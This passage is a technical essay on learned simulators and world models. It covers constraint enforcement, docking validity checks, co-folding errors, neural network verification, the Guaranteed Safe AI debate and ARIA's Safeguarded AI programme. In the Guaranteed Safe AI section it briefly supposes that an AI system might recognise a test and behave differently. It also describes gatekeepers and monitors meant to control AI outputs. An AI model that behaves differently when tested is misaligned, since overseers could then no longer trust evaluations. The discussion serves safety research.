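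When a tool's software is available, researchers can check a sample of verdicts by repeating those runs with the real software on an isolated machine, using fake accounts and data. The sample should include passes as well as failures, because checking only the failures can't reveal runs that passed in the simulator but would fail with the real software.

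## Enforcing rules on a network's outputs

Tests measure how often a learned simulator is wrong on the cases tested. Developers can also use ordinary code to enforce a rule on every output, including untested ones. The four main ways to do this provide different guarantees.

| Method | How it works | What holds when the network is in use |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty in training | Training adds a cost for each broken rule | Nothing |
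| Built-in structure | A formula that can't break the rule computes the output | The rule, for every input and any weights |
| Correction | Code moves each output to a nearby one that obeys the rule | The rule, exactly or to a set tolerance, if the correction succeeds |
| Checker | A separate program rejects outputs that break the rule | No accepted output breaks the rule, but the program may reject them all |

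Engineers call a penalty a soft constraint, and a rule that every output must obey a hard constraint.

### Penalties and corrections

When the correct balances were 70 and 80, the ledger network's answer of 70 and 81 had a lower squared error than 69 and 81, although only the second pair has the correct total of 150. A developer can reverse that ranking by adding a penalty of, say, twice the squared error in the total. The loss is then 1 + 2 = 3 for 70 and 81, and 2 + 0 = 2 for 69 and 81.

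The penalty affects only how training sets the weights. After training, the program never compares the total with 150. *HardNet++* (Goertzen, Alim and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about penalties in general.

A correction acts on the output itself. It replaces 70 and 81 with the nearest pair that adds up to 150. The total is 1 too high, so the smallest change takes half a unit from each balance:

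```
corrected = y - A⁺ (A y - b)
          = (70, 81) - (0.5, 0.5) * (151 - 150)
          = (69.5, 80.5)
```

Here y is the network's output, A is the row (1, 1) that adds the two balances, and b is the required total. The pseudoinverse A⁺ turns an error in the total into the smallest change in the balances that removes the error.

The total is now right, but both balances are wrong, and the first was right before the correction. The squared error did fall, from 1 to 0.5. If the rule is linear and the true answer obeys it, moving an output that breaks the rule to the nearest allowed point always brings it closer to the truth. The improvement may be tiny, though. An output of 20 and 131 becomes 19.5 and 130.5, which has the right total, but each balance is still off by about 50.

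HardNet, a network layer, extends this formula to rules with upper and lower limits, and leaves outputs already within those limits unchanged. According to *Constraint-Aware Decision Support for Tactical Air Mission Planning* (2026), HardNet's guarantee holds for every input and every setting of the weights if A has full row rank, meaning no rule is a combination of the others. *CAffNet* (2026) removes this restriction and proves, under one stated assumption, that its outputs satisfy any number of linear rules, even redundant ones. *Pinet* (2025) handles rules whose allowed outputs form a convex set, which contains the straight line between any two of its points.

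Nonlinear rules, such as a fixed distance between two atoms, are harder to enforce. HardNet++ replaces each nonlinear rule with a linear approximation, corrects the output to fit, and repeats. Goertzen and colleagues show that, under certain conditions, these corrections bring the output within any tolerance a developer chooses.

### Structures that cannot break the rule

A ledger network that predicts only the amount to move can't change the total. The same structure can conserve heat in the rod from the section on solvers, whose cells had temperatures of 0, 0, 100, 0 and 0. The network predicts the heat that crosses each border between cells, and ordinary code moves it:

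```
new u[i] = u[i] + F[i-1] - F[i]
```

F[i] is the flow from cell i to cell i + 1. Every flow inside the rod is subtracted from one cell and added to the next, so it doesn't change the total. If the network predicts that 25 units leave the middle cell on each side, the result is 0, 25, 50, 25 and 0, as in the solver. If it wrongly predicts 40 to the left and 10 to the right, the result is 0, 40, 50, 10 and 0, but the total is still 100, apart from rounding.

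A particle simulator can conserve momentum even when a network computes the forces. If a network f computes a force from the data on two particles, i and j, the code can apply f(i, j) − f(j, i) to particle i and the negative of that to particle j. The two forces are then equal and opposite whatever f returns.

Energy needs a different structure. Hamiltonian neural networks, which Greydanus, Dzamba and Yosinski introduced in 2019, output a single number H for each position q and momentum p. The code then gets the motion from the slopes of H, using Hamilton's equations from classical mechanics:

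```
dq/dt =  ∂H/∂p
dp/dt = -∂H/∂q

dH/dt = (∂H/∂q)(dq/dt) + (∂H/∂p)(dp/dt)
      = (∂H/∂q)(∂H/∂p) - (∂H/∂p)(∂H/∂q) = 0
```

A Hamiltonian neural network learns a function H and computes the motion from its derivatives using Hamilton's equations. These equations keep H constant along the motion, whatever function the network has learned. Force fields that compute forces from a learned energy rely on a similar structure.

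This proof assumes continuous time, but a computer advances in discrete steps. For a weight on a spring with position q, momentum p and energy H = (q² + p²)/2, the simplest update with a step of 0.1 multiplies H by 1.01 at every step, so the energy grows 2.7-fold in 100 steps. Updating the momentum first, then using the new momentum to update the position, keeps H close to its starting value.

The structure also conserves the learned H, which may not be the real energy. It is wrong for a system that loses energy, such as the bouncing ball in the box, because a plain Hamiltonian network can't represent that loss however much data it gets.

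### NeuralGCM

A more ambitious approach keeps most of the hand-written program. NeuralGCM, which Google Research and its partners published in *Nature* in 2024, simulates the atmosphere with a conventional solver for large-scale air flow and a network for everything too small for the grid, such as clouds. At each step:

1. The solver computes how winds, temperature and moisture change under the equations of fluid motion on a rotating planet.
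2. The network looks at one vertical column of air at a time and predicts the extra changes due to clouds, radiation, rain and small-scale turbulence.
3. Code adds the two sets of changes and advances the state.

The developers made the solver differentiable so that they could train the network through it. They ran the combined model for up to five simulated days at a time, compared its output with the reanalysis of past weather, and adjusted the network's weights to reduce the error. The network therefore learned to work with this particular solver, including its inaccuracies.

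NeuralGCM's ensemble forecasts were about as accurate as those of ECMWF's physics-based ensemble up to 15 days ahead. NeuralGCM also kept a more realistic balance between winds and pressure than GraphCast, a fully learned model. Unlike most learned weather models of the time, it could simulate decades of climate.

However, the hand-written core's guarantees cover only its own part of the calculation. The network's contribution can still add or remove energy. Of 37 simulations meant to run for 40 years, 22 finished without becoming unstable. When the seas were much warmer than any in the training data, the model's response differed from the predictions of physical climate models.

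Explicit rules can also make up for knowledge that a network loses in training. *Neuro-Symbolic Synergy for World Modeling* (2026) trained a Llama language model on recorded transitions from crafting in Minecraft, and the model's accuracy at predicting the results of smelting fell from 55 per cent to about a third. Combined with explicit rules, the model reached 98 per cent. These rules came from an automatic search of the data, so they too could have been wrong.

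### Checking molecules

The clearest evidence of what a checker can do comes from drug research. Docking means predicting where a small molecule, the ligand, sits on a protein and in what pose. Researchers usually count a prediction as correct if the root-mean-square distance between the ligand's predicted and measured atom positions is within 2 ångströms. That is slightly longer than a typical carbon–carbon bond, so a pose can pass even if the molecule in it could not exist.

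Buttenschoen, Morris and Deane (2023), in *PoseBusters*, introduced a program that looks for such impossible poses. Its tests fall into three groups:

- The ligand must have the same formula, bonds and handedness as the real molecule.
- Its bond lengths and angles must be no more than 25 per cent outside standard limits, and its aromatic rings must be flat to within 0.25 ångströms. Its energy can be at most 100 times the average for 50 computer-generated shapes of the same molecule.
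- Its atoms must not come too close to the protein's. The minimum distance is 75 per cent of the sum of the two atoms' radii, and less than 7.5 per cent of the ligand's volume may overlap with the protein.

They set the limits loosely enough that nearly all measured structures pass, then tested five neural docking programs and two conventional ones, Gold and AutoDock Vina. The table shows results on 85 well-known complexes, each a protein with its ligand.

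| Program | Type | Within 2 Å | Within 2 Å and valid |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiffDock | Neural | 72% | 47% |
| TankBind | Neural | 59% | 6% |
| Uni-Mol | Neural | 45% | 12% |
| Gold | Conventional | 67% | 64% |
| AutoDock Vina | Conventional | 58% | 56% |

DiffDock, which had looked like the best program, dropped to third. Most of these complexes were in the networks' training data. On 308 newer ones, DiffDock was still the best of the networks but produced an accurate and valid pose for only 12 per cent, compared with 55 per cent for Gold and 58 per cent for Vina. Buttenschoen and colleagues used a hand-written force field to adjust the ligands afterwards, which repaired many of the networks' poses, but not enough for the networks to overtake the conventional programs.

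Those figures are out of date. *Pearl* (2025) reports that its model placed 85.1 per cent of ligands in the PoseBusters set within 2 ångströms, counting the best of five attempts, and 84.7 per cent when the pose also had to be valid. Boltz-1x, which steers its output towards valid structures, reached 74.2 per cent with the validity requirement. *Few-step Cofolding with All-Atom Flow Maps* (2026) gives validity rates of 90 to 92 per cent for its own model and 89 per cent for Boltz-1x. It also found that the checker rejected some accurate poses in which the ligand binds to an ion and so sits closer to it than the limits allow.

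Some recent models still produce impossible structures unless their outputs are corrected. Qurat-ul-ain, Teh and colleagues (2026) found in *Inference-Time Projection for Physically Valid Biomolecular Diffusion Models* that Boltz-2 produced a valid structure for only 50 per cent of 164 complexes, judged by criteria similar to PoseBusters'. They added a correction that pushes overlapping atoms apart and repairs the ligand's bonds, angles and rings. The share of valid structures rose to 100 per cent, but the share of ligands within 2 ångströms of the correct position stayed at 62 per cent.

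This is the ledger example on a larger scale. A program can check whether two atoms overlap using only the prediction, but it needs the measured structure to check whether the ligand is in the right place.

The timing of the correction mattered a great deal. Boltz-2 builds a structure by removing noise in 200 steps, and Qurat-ul-ain and colleagues corrected it during roughly the last 40, when the structure was nearly settled. Each correction moved an atom by at most 0.45 ångströms. The network undid about 92 per cent of each correction at the next step, but the remainder accumulated over the steps. On 134 targets where Boltz-2 had produced invalid structures, a single correction after the last step produced valid structures for only 22 per cent. Repeating that correction until the rules held raised this to 90 per cent but slightly reduced accuracy.

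Because each movement is limited, the 100 per cent is a test result and not a guarantee. It also covers only the rules that the correction enforces, which exclude, for example, strain from twisted bonds. In *Physically Valid Biomolecular Interaction Modeling with Gauss-Seidel Projection*, Chen, Guo and colleagues (2025) aim for a stronger result by searching for the nearest valid structure and training the network together with that search. They point out that steering, the method in Boltz-1x, can't rule out invalid structures because its pressure on the network is always finite.

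### Altered binding sites

A valid molecule in the wrong place is harder to catch. In *Investigating whether deep learning models for co-folding learn the physics*, Masters, Mahmoud and Lill (2025) checked for this error by changing proteins so that a ligand should no longer bind. They tested four co-folding models, which predict a protein's shape and its ligand's position together: AlphaFold 3, RoseTTAFold All-Atom, Chai-1 and Boltz-1.

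Their main example was CDK2, a protein that binds ATP, the molecule that carries energy in cells. They made three different sets of changes to the 11 amino acids that touch ATP, and used a physics simulation to estimate how often ATP would still be bound.

| Change to the binding site | Simulated chance that ATP is bound | What the models predicted |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61% | ATP in the site |
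| All 11 replaced with glycine, the smallest amino acid | 42% | All four kept the same pose |
| All 11 replaced with phenylalanine, which is bulky and repels water | 0% | Two kept ATP fully in the site, and the others moved it but stayed near |
| Each replaced with a very different amino acid | 0% | ATP still in the site |

The glycine result is weaker evidence than it looks, because ATP stayed in the site 42 per cent of the time even in the simulation. This caveat does not apply to the other two changes. Masters and colleagues then tested all three changes on 285 other complexes with AlphaFold 3. When AlphaFold 3 had placed the ligand correctly in the original protein, it kept the same pose in more than half of the altered ones.

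They suggest this happens because co-folding models rely on related protein sequences and known structures retrieved from databases. After a dozen changes to the protein's sequence, the search probably still returns the same sequences and structures, so much of the model's input is identical.

A checker would catch some of these errors, such as the overlapping atoms in several predictions for crowded sites, but it would miss others. In another test, Masters and colleagues replaced ATP's negatively charged end with positively charged groups, which the site should repel. In the simulation, these molecules were never bound in the original pose. All four models still placed the first of them in the site, and two models barely changed the position of even the most strongly charged one. None of the predictions in this test had overlapping atoms or distorted bonds for a checker to catch.

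The models' confidence scores may not help either. *Adversarial Sequence Mutations in AlphaFold and ESMFold Reveal Nonphysical Structural Invariance* found that AlphaFold 3's confidence scores and predicted structures changed little under heavy mutation. On average, up to 40 per cent of a protein's amino acids could change before the predicted fold changed.

Other researchers have found that these models do more than memorise. *Large scale prospective evaluation of co-folding across 557 Mac1-ligand complexes* compared three of them with a conventional docking program on newly measured structures of one enzyme. The models put 92 to 94 per cent of the ligands in the right area, against the docking program's 83 per cent, and could predict accurate poses for ligands unlike those in their training data. This is good evidence that they can handle new ligands, but the enzyme's binding site was intact,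 so it doesn't address the results of the altered-site tests.

*What Do Co-Folding Models Learn?* (Hasyim, 2026) examined the whole range of shapes that Boltz-2 can generate for a molecule, including rare ones. The model had learned physically reasonable changes of shape but favoured states close to the crystal structures in its training data. Hasyim concludes that the model has learned some physics and also memorised examples.

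The same bias can mislead someone studying an unaltered drug. Zovegalisib binds to a hidden pocket on its target protein, away from the site where ATP binds. In *Benchmarking Protein–Ligand Cofolding Models*, every model tested put it in the ATP site, about 16 ångströms from its true position.

### Warnings at run time

When no rule separates right answers from wrong ones, a developer can still try to estimate which predictions are unreliable. Conformal prediction does this by attaching a margin of error to each prediction. For the ball in the box, it would work as follows:

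1. Run the network on 99 recorded cases that it did not train on.
2. Sort the 99 errors by size and take the 90th, say 4 centimetres.
3. Report every new prediction as "within 4 centimetres".

The true position then falls within the margin at least 90 per cent of the time, because the new error is equally likely to rank anywhere among all 100 errors and so has a 90 per cent chance of being among the 90 smallest. This guarantee requires no assumption about the network or the physics, but it does require exchangeability, meaning that the 99 old cases and the new one would be equally likely in any order.

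An agent that trains in the simulator breaks this assumption, because training steers it toward situations that differ from the recorded ones. Successive steps of a rollout also break it, because errors grow over the rollout. A developer can avoid the second problem by treating the error of a whole rollout as one case. For the ANYmal D robot simulator, the correction to the uncertainty estimate was several times larger at 100 steps than at one, so the calibration would have to use rollouts as long as those the policy trains on.

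Even when exchangeability holds, the 90 per cent is an average over all cases. In the drop from half a metre, one step in 32 is an impact. The margin could miss the true value at every impact and still reach 90 per cent overall if it covered 93 per cent of the other steps. The user would get no warning at the impacts, where the network is most likely to fail.

Another kind of warning is based on how much the input differs from the training data. The developer records the network's internal values for the training data. For each new input, the code measures how far the network's internal values are from the recorded ones, and withholds the output if the distance exceeds a set limit. In a rollout, the code has to repeat this check at every step, because the simulation can start in a state similar to the training data and drift into one that isn't.

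Such a detector gives no warning when the network gets a familiar case wrong, for example by smoothing over an ordinary bounce. It can also miss a change that it doesn't measure. If the altered proteins did bring up the same database entries as the originals, a detector based on those entries would have accepted them as familiar.

Lakshmanan and Chopra (2026), in *Hybrid Neural World Models*, compare the network with itself. They train it to predict the state after any of several time spans in one pass. They then ask for the state after time T in two ways, with one long step and with two steps of half the length, and measure the difference:

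```
warning = | f(s, T)  -  f( f(s, T/2), T/2 ) |
```

In the real system, two half steps always lead to the same state as one full step, so a large difference between the network's predictions for the two means that at least one is wrong. If the difference exceeds a limit, the code discards the network's answer and runs the conventional solver.

Lakshmanan and Chopra tested this on chemical waves, on gas flow with shock waves, and on a ball bouncing in a cube. They scored the warning by how often it ranked a prediction with a large error above one with a smaller error, where guessing gives 0.5. The warning averaged 0.82, compared with 0.77 for disagreement among three separately trained networks and 0.69 for a version of conformal prediction that adapts its margins to each case. For the ball, they also checked conserved quantities. The change in energy was a fairly good warning, but the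 change in momentum was no better than guessing, because a real bounce also changes the ball's momentum.

Sending the most suspicious quarter of cases to the solver cut the average error by 43 to 52 per cent, whereas a random quarter would have cut it by 25 per cent. On the same processor, the network alone was 72 times as fast as the solver for the chemical waves and 26 times as fast for the gas. With a quarter of the cases going to the solver, the whole system was only about three times as fast as the solver alone, and could not have been more than four times as fast however fast the network was.

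The check misses errors that the long step and the half steps share. A simulator with half-strength gravity would give the same answer either way, and so would one that returned its input unchanged. Lakshmanan and Chopra produced the second failure when they trained networks only to make the two answers agree. The disagreement fell about a millionfold, but the error against the solver stayed the same.

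The warning also failed for balls whose gravity and bounciness were far outside the training range. Its score for predictions 16 steps ahead fell to 0.44, slightly worse than guessing. The network predicted the wrong number of wall collisions, and these errors no longer showed up as a difference between one step and two. The limit for calling the solver has a related weakness, because Lakshmanan and Chopra set it using held-out cases, which have to resemble the cases that arise in use. The fallback also requires a solver, so it doesn't help where people trained a network because nobody could write one.

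## Proofs about learned models, and models that write the program instead

A run-time checker examines each output after the network produces it. For some networks, a program called a verifier can prove in advance that no input in a stated range leads to a forbidden output. The verifier computes bounds on what the network can return rather than trying each input, because the range can contain infinitely many.

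### Bounds for a whole range of inputs

Most units in a network multiply their inputs by weights, add up the results and apply a fixed function. A common choice of function is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Take a tiny network with one input x, one ReLU unit h and one output y:

```
h = max(0, 2x - 1)
y = x - h
```

Suppose we want to prove that y never exceeds 0.6 when x is between 0 and 1. The simplest method passes the whole interval through the network, one operation at a time:

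1. If x is between 0 and 1, then 2x − 1 is between −1 and 1.
2. ReLU replaces the negative values with zero, so h is between 0 and 1.
3. The largest x minus the smallest h is 1, and the smallest x minus the largest h is −1, so y is between −1 and 1.

These bounds are correct but too wide to prove the claim. The third step combines x = 1 with h = 0, although h is 1 when x is 1.

One remedy is to split the problem where the ReLU unit switches on. If x is at most 0.5, then h is 0 and y equals x, which is at most 0.5. If x is above 0.5, then h is 2x − 1 and y equals 1 − x, which is below 0.5. So y never exceeds 0.5, which proves the claim. But every extra ReLU unit can double the number of cases, and 50 units could produce more than a thousand trillion cases.

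Better tools track how each unit depends on the input. In this network, h always lies between the lines x − 0.5 and x. Subtracting these lines from x shows that y is between 0 and 0.5, without splitting into cases. The verifier α,β-CROWN adjusts the slopes of such lines to get the tightest bounds it can, and splits into cases only where the lines aren't enough.

### What size of network the tools can handle

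α,β-CROWN won the 2026 edition of the field's annual competition, which Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) describe in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. Each of its 3,618 problems consists of a network, a property and a time limit. A tool earns 10 points for a correct proof or a correct counterexample, and loses 150 for a wrong answer. Second place among the 13 tools went to Vibecheck, which two researchers created in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code.

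The competition's networks range from about 100 weights to 138 million, but a network's inclusion doesn't mean that any tool has proved anything about it. Size is only one source of difficulty. A much-used set of aircraft collision-avoidance networks has 13,000 weights and only 5 inputs, while the 138-million-weight image classifier has about 150,000 inputs and accounts for 18 of the problems.

Simulators that generate video are much larger than the networks in the competition. MIRA, the learned football game, has 5 billion weights, about 36 times as many as the largest of those networks. Proving something about a rollout is even harder, because the verifier has to pass its bounds through the same network at every step, and any looseness in the bounds can grow.

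Rounding is another complication, because many verifiers reason about exact real numbers while computers round the result of each operation. Ladner and colleagues explain that a counterexample very close to the limit can therefore be valid in one program and invalid in another. For 2026, they specified which software checks counterexamples, which made the verdicts repeatable but did not remove the problem. At least one tool, PyRAT, accounts for rounding when it runs on an ordinary processor.

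### Proofs about a controller and a learned model

A verifier can also prove properties of a controller and a learned model combined. Suppose one network controls the water level in a tank, which must stay between 2 and 8 metres, and a second network predicts the level one minute later. The verifier treats the two as one network and proves that from any level between 2 and 8 metres, the predicted next level is between 2.3 and 7.7 metres. Every predicted level is within the starting range, so the same proof covers the predictions for every later minute.

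Such a proof applies to the model, not the real tank. If a leak lowers the real level by half a metre more than the model predicts, the water can fall to 1.8 metres even though the proof is correct. To apply the result to the real tank, an engineer needs a limit on the model's error. If the real level never differs from the prediction by more than 0.2 metres, it stays between 2.1 and 7.9 metres. But this limit has to hold for every level in the range, and a test on recordings normally gives only an average error.

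Katz, Corso and colleagues used a similar method in 2021 for a network that steers a taxiing aircraft from camera images. They trained a second network to generate the camera image for each position of the aircraft, joined it to the controller, and proved that the aircraft would stay on the runway. The guarantee holds only for images that the generator can produce, so they also measured how well those images covered the real ones.

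In one related set of problems in the competition, a network generates pictures of a vehicle at a chosen distance ahead of the car, a second network judges them, and the verifier examines the two networks together. A proof describes the second network's response to the generated pictures, which may differ from what a real camera would record. Other problems concern the stability of a controlled system and use tiny networks, with 275 weights in one set and between 1,000 and 4,000 in another.

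In *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably*, Delgrange (2026) proposes measuring the model's error continuously while an agent learns. Suppose a delivery robot has trained mostly in a warehouse's main corridor and then finds a shortcut. Its learned model predicts that the shortcut is safe, but its training data contains none of the forklifts that use it. Delgrange's proposed verifier would mark the route as uncertified because too little data supports the prediction. The paper is a research agenda, and Delgrange notes that current estimates of this kind of error are conservative and often assume that the data won't change.

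### The Guaranteed Safe AI proposal

The most ambitious plan for using proofs in this way is Guaranteed Safe AI. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, define it by three parts. A world model describes mathematically how an AI system's outputs affect the world. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier then produces a proof, or a bound on the probability of failure, showing that the system meets the specification according to the world model. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

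1. AI systems that could do serious harm should meet a quantitative safety standard, as aircraft and nuclear plants do.
2. Tests alone can't show that they meet it.
3. Harm depends on what an output causes, so a guarantee needs a model of the world.
4. With a world model and a safety specification, a verifier can provide the guarantee.
5. Advances in AI will make all three parts much cheaper to build.
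6. Therefore developers and funders should invest heavily in this approach.

Dalrymple and colleagues illustrate the second premise with a self-driving car that completes a million miles without a failure. The result holds only while conditions stay the same, and other drivers may become more aggressive once they are used to such cars. An AI system might also recognise a test and behave differently. This premise is well supported, and so is the third. For instance, checking a chatbot's words against a rule can't show whether its advice will hurt someone.

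The fourth premise carries most of the weight, because the guarantee can only be as good as the world model. Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models by how much safety they would provide if they worked:

| Level | World model |
|---|---|
| 0 | None; the assumptions are hidden in the training data |
| 1 | A trained black-box simulator |
| 2 | A learned system that produces models of cause and effect, tested against models made by people |
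| 3 | Models of cause and effect that human experts have fully audited |
| 4 | Models formally proved to be sound simplifications of the laws of physics |
| 5 | None needed, because the proof covers every possible world |

GameNGen, Genie and the ANYmal robot simulator are all at level 1. A proof based on one of them would inherit errors that nobody can find by reading the model.

One of their footnotes shows how a model's errors weaken a guarantee. If the world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a policy proved safe for n steps is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. For ε = 0.001 and n = 1,000, that lower bound is only 37 per cent. Someone also has to establish ε by other means, because a proof inside the model can't supply it.

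### How to know that the world model is right

Zac Hatfield-Dodds's central objection in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* is that with a proof relative to a world model, "you haven't actually solved the problem, you've just moved it around", because developers still have to show that the model matches reality. Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used library for testing programs, would rather they spent the time working out directly what could go wrong.

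Nora Ammann, one of Dalrymple's co-authors, answered this and other criticisms in *In Response to Critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025). Ammann mainly replies that a world model can be incomplete and still support a guarantee, as long as it is a sound overapproximation, meaning it allows for everything the real system could do, and possibly more. A model that predicts only "the temperature will stay below 50 degrees" is imprecise, but if the prediction is always true, an engineer can safely rely on it.

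This is a good reply for systems with known limits, but it is less convincing where a limit on the possible outcomes would either be wrong or rule out almost nothing. For people, Dalrymple and colleagues suggest a model that allows a set of behaviours and a proof that covers all of them. But if a model of a street lets a pedestrian do anything at any moment, nobody can prove that a moving car is safe. A narrower set makes a proof possible, but someone has to justify assuming that no pedestrian will ever do anything outside it. In a comment on Ammann's post, Hatfield-Dodds calls it "risible" to expect approximations that are both sound and informative. Another commenter, who broadly agrees, asks how anyone would build such an approximation for human psychology.

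The dispute is sharpest over biology. Tegmark and Omohundro proposed in 2023 that machines for making DNA should work only with a proof of safety. Hatfield-Dodds replies that this would take about a thousand years of progress in microbiology, since nobody knows what much of our genetic material does. Ammann argues that a guarantee against infection requires much less than simulating a body. It would be enough to show that none of a virus's proteins can interact with the proteins on human cells in a way that lets the virus enter. This rule is conservative, so it would also block some helpful gene therapies.

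However, the rule is sound only if every prediction that a protein can't help a virus enter is correct. Current networks are a doubtful source of such predictions, since co-folding models placed ATP in binding sites altered to repel it. Omohundro's simpler answer is to let the machine make only sequences on a list approved by a biosafety board. Code can enforce the list exactly, but the safety of the listed sequences then rests on the board's judgement rather than on a proof.

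Ammann also relies on a monitor that compares observations with the world model's predictions while the system is running, and hands control to a simpler backup system if they diverge. The verifier then only has to prove at each step that the backup could still recover over the next two steps, rather than that the main controller is safe forever. The guarantee depends on the world model being right, and the monitor tests that condition, so Hatfield-Dodds goes too far in objecting that monitoring would be pointless if there really were a guarantee. But the system's safety then also depends on the monitor detecting an error early enough for the backup to recover.

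Another objection, from Hatfield-Dodds, is that a model with even a few billion weights is far beyond what the tools can usefully verify. Ammann largely agrees, but replies that the plan doesn't require verifying the weights. The AI system can remain a black box as long as it submits each proposed solution together with a proof. A small program called a gatekeeper checks the proof, which is much easier than finding it, and blocks the solution if the check fails.

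Ammann accepts that the approach works best where the science is solid and chaotic effects don't dominate, as in electrical grids and supply chains. It is a poor fit for chatbots, or for problems that depend on what particular people do. Hatfield-Dodds complains that advocates cite closed, well-understood domains to argue that the plan is feasible, but the dangers of general AI to argue that it is important. This is a fair criticism of the argument as a whole, because the first premise covers every dangerous system, while the fourth is plausible only for some of them. It doesn't refute Ammann's narrower claim that the approach deserves serious investment even though it isn't a complete solution.

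### ARIA's change of course

The largest test of these ideas is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public funder of speculative research. Dalrymple set it up, and Ammann now directs it. The original plan, from early 2024, was to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in safety-critical industries under mathematical guarantees. The programme's founders hoped this would build a consensus that powerful AI should act on the world only through gatekeepers.

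ARIA had reserved £18 million for a non-profit to develop the machine-learning part. In November 2025, shortly before applications closed, it stopped the selection process. Dalrymple explains in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that general AI models had improved faster than expected, so many of the abilities the money would have funded were likely to arrive anyway. This supports the fifth premise of the argument, that AI will make proofs easier to produce.

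The revised thesis, published in May 2026 as Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, moves the £18 million to tools for writing and checking formal models, and judges that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The programme now aims to make society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page says that ARIA has dropped a planned second round of funding for cyber-physical systems, in which software controls physical equipment. It also says that events have disproved an earlier hypothesis that high-risk AI might not be made openly available.

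The agency is now spending £22 million on eight projects that test whether AI can help prove that production software and hardware are secure. Their targets include software for containing AI agents and code that runs on millions of Android devices. A second call is open on a rolling basis. According to its funding page, also titled *Safeguarded AI*, teams work in eight-week cycles to build components with machine-checked proofs, and a separate team attacks each component.

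ARIA says it made the move because cyberattacks are urgent and software gives fast feedback. Software also suits the method because much of the world model is the program itself, which the verifier can read exactly. An American military research programme had already shown that this works. Its proved components, such as the operating-system core seL4, withstood sustained attacks by expert testers on real systems, including a helicopter. These proofs still rest on assumptions about the hardware and the attacker.

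Ammann still wants to extend the tools to energy, transport and medical devices later. According to the thesis, as AI takes over more of the proving, trust will rest on the specifications and assumptions, so people will need to examine those most carefully. The programme ends in late 2027.

### A language model that writes the simulator

One way to build a world model that people can read is to have a language model write it as a program. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest this for systems too complex to model by hand, and think the result could reach level 2, 3 or even 4, depending on how thoroughly people check it. (Meta's Code World Model, despite its name, predicts what programs will do and doesn't write simulators.) The usual loop has six steps:

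1. A developer defines the format of the state and the actions, and collects recorded transitions and any known rules.
2. The language model writes a function that takes a state and an action and returns the next state.
3. Ordinary code runs the function in isolation, and rejects it if it crashes, returns the wrong format or breaks a stated invariant.
4. A test program gives the function each recorded state and action, and compares its answer with the recorded next state.
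5. The language model receives the mismatches and repairs the function. Steps 3 to 5 repeat until the function passes or the developer gives up.
6. The developer freezes the function, which from then on runs without the language model.

Suppose the first program for the ball in the box reverses the ball's direction at the floor without reducing its speed. For an impact at 3.1 metres per second, it predicts a rebound at 3.1, but the recording shows 2.5. The language model can work out the missing factor, about 0.8, and correct one line. The correction applies to every bounce at every speed, whereas a network would have to learn the jump in velocity from many examples.

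WorldCoder, which Tang, Key and Ellis introduced in 2024, was an early agent of this kind. It explored grid-based puzzles and household tasks and wrote a Python program to explain what it had seen. The program also had to predict that the agent could reach a reward, which gave the agent a reason to try something new. If the attempt failed, the agent could use the new transition to repair the program. WorldCoder needed much less experience than deep reinforcement learning, and it could adapt to a new environment by editing its code.

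In 2025, researchers at Google DeepMind applied the method to ten board and card games, four newly invented so that the language model couldn't have seen them. The model turned each game's written rules and some sample play into a Python program that listed the legal moves and computed their results. For the five games with hidden information, such as an opponent's cards, it also wrote code to guess the hidden part of the state. A conventional search algorithm then used the program to plan ahead. This combination matched or beat Gemini 2.5 Pro choosing moves itself in nine of the ten games.

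*World-Time Compute with Verified Code World Models* (Schwoebel, Semenec and colleagues, 2026) compares generated programs with predictions made one step at a time in three small simulated worlds: a software team's backlog, a shared orchard and a queue of patients. Hand-written programs supplied the ground truth. The generated programs matched it exactly in all 24 rollouts of 20 steps, while a language model that predicted each next state completed none of its 24 correctly. On questions far outside the normal range, the generated programs were right every time, and a small network trained on 10,000 transitions was never right.

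The contrast is real, but it overstates the gap between code and the best learned simulators. Schwoebel and colleagues used small language models that run on consumer hardware, and Li and colleagues' trained text simulators did far better in similarly simple worlds. The generated programs also had an advantage because the language model that wrote them was given the rules in plain language. The test therefore shows that a language model can turn known rules into correct code, but not that it can discover rules nobody has written down.

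Schwoebel and colleagues then used such programs to produce training data for language models. They trained the models on examples from 60 generated worlds that posed diagnostic problems, and tested them on 20 others. Accuracy rose by 29 points for a model with half a billion weights, but by only 3 points for one with 32 billion, which was within the noise. In a separate test on puzzles that people had written, a model trained on 128 worlds solved 40 per cent of the problems in 60 new ones, but only 6 per cent when the researchers deliberately corrupted the answers in the training data. Training on data from a simulator with a wrong rule could therefore seriously harm a model's performance.

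### Does verified code add rollout error?

Schwoebel and colleagues claim that once a program reproduces the declared rules exactly, "the dynamics add no rollout error". This is correct in the narrow sense that if the program agrees with the real system in every state a rollout can reach, the thousandth step is as accurate as the first.

But the claim assumes the agreement that a user needs to establish. In their system, "verified" means only that the program has the right format and keeps its invariants on a set of test cases, with an optional review by a second language model. These checks raised accuracy, but when a weak model with 3 billion weights wrote the programs, every program passed, although none handled all of its cases correctly.

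A wrong rule in a program also produces errors that grow. If a real ball keeps 75 per cent of its speed at each bounce and the program uses 80 per cent every time, the simulated ball is 7 per cent too fast after one bounce and 38 per cent too fast after five.

Schwoebel and colleagues acknowledge that errors can remain in the specification and in perception. A shop's written rules may omit that a cancelled order returns an item to stock, and a program that follows them exactly will report too little stock. Perception supplies the starting state, so if a camera counts 100 boxes on a shelf that holds 98, even a flawless stock program will be wrong by two from then on. In a chaotic system, the initial error would also grow.

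Cases that the tests missed are a third source of error. If every recording of the ball starts with a drop from half a metre, the ball never reaches the ceiling, and a program without the ceiling rule passes every test. A coverage tool wouldn't help, because it lists the lines of code that no test has run, and the missing rule was never written. Rare events cause the same problem in larger systems. If a rule matters in 1 transition out of 10,000, a random sample of 1,000 transitions has a 90 per cent chance of containing no example of it. An agent trained in the simulator may then find and exploit the gap, as it would an error in a network.

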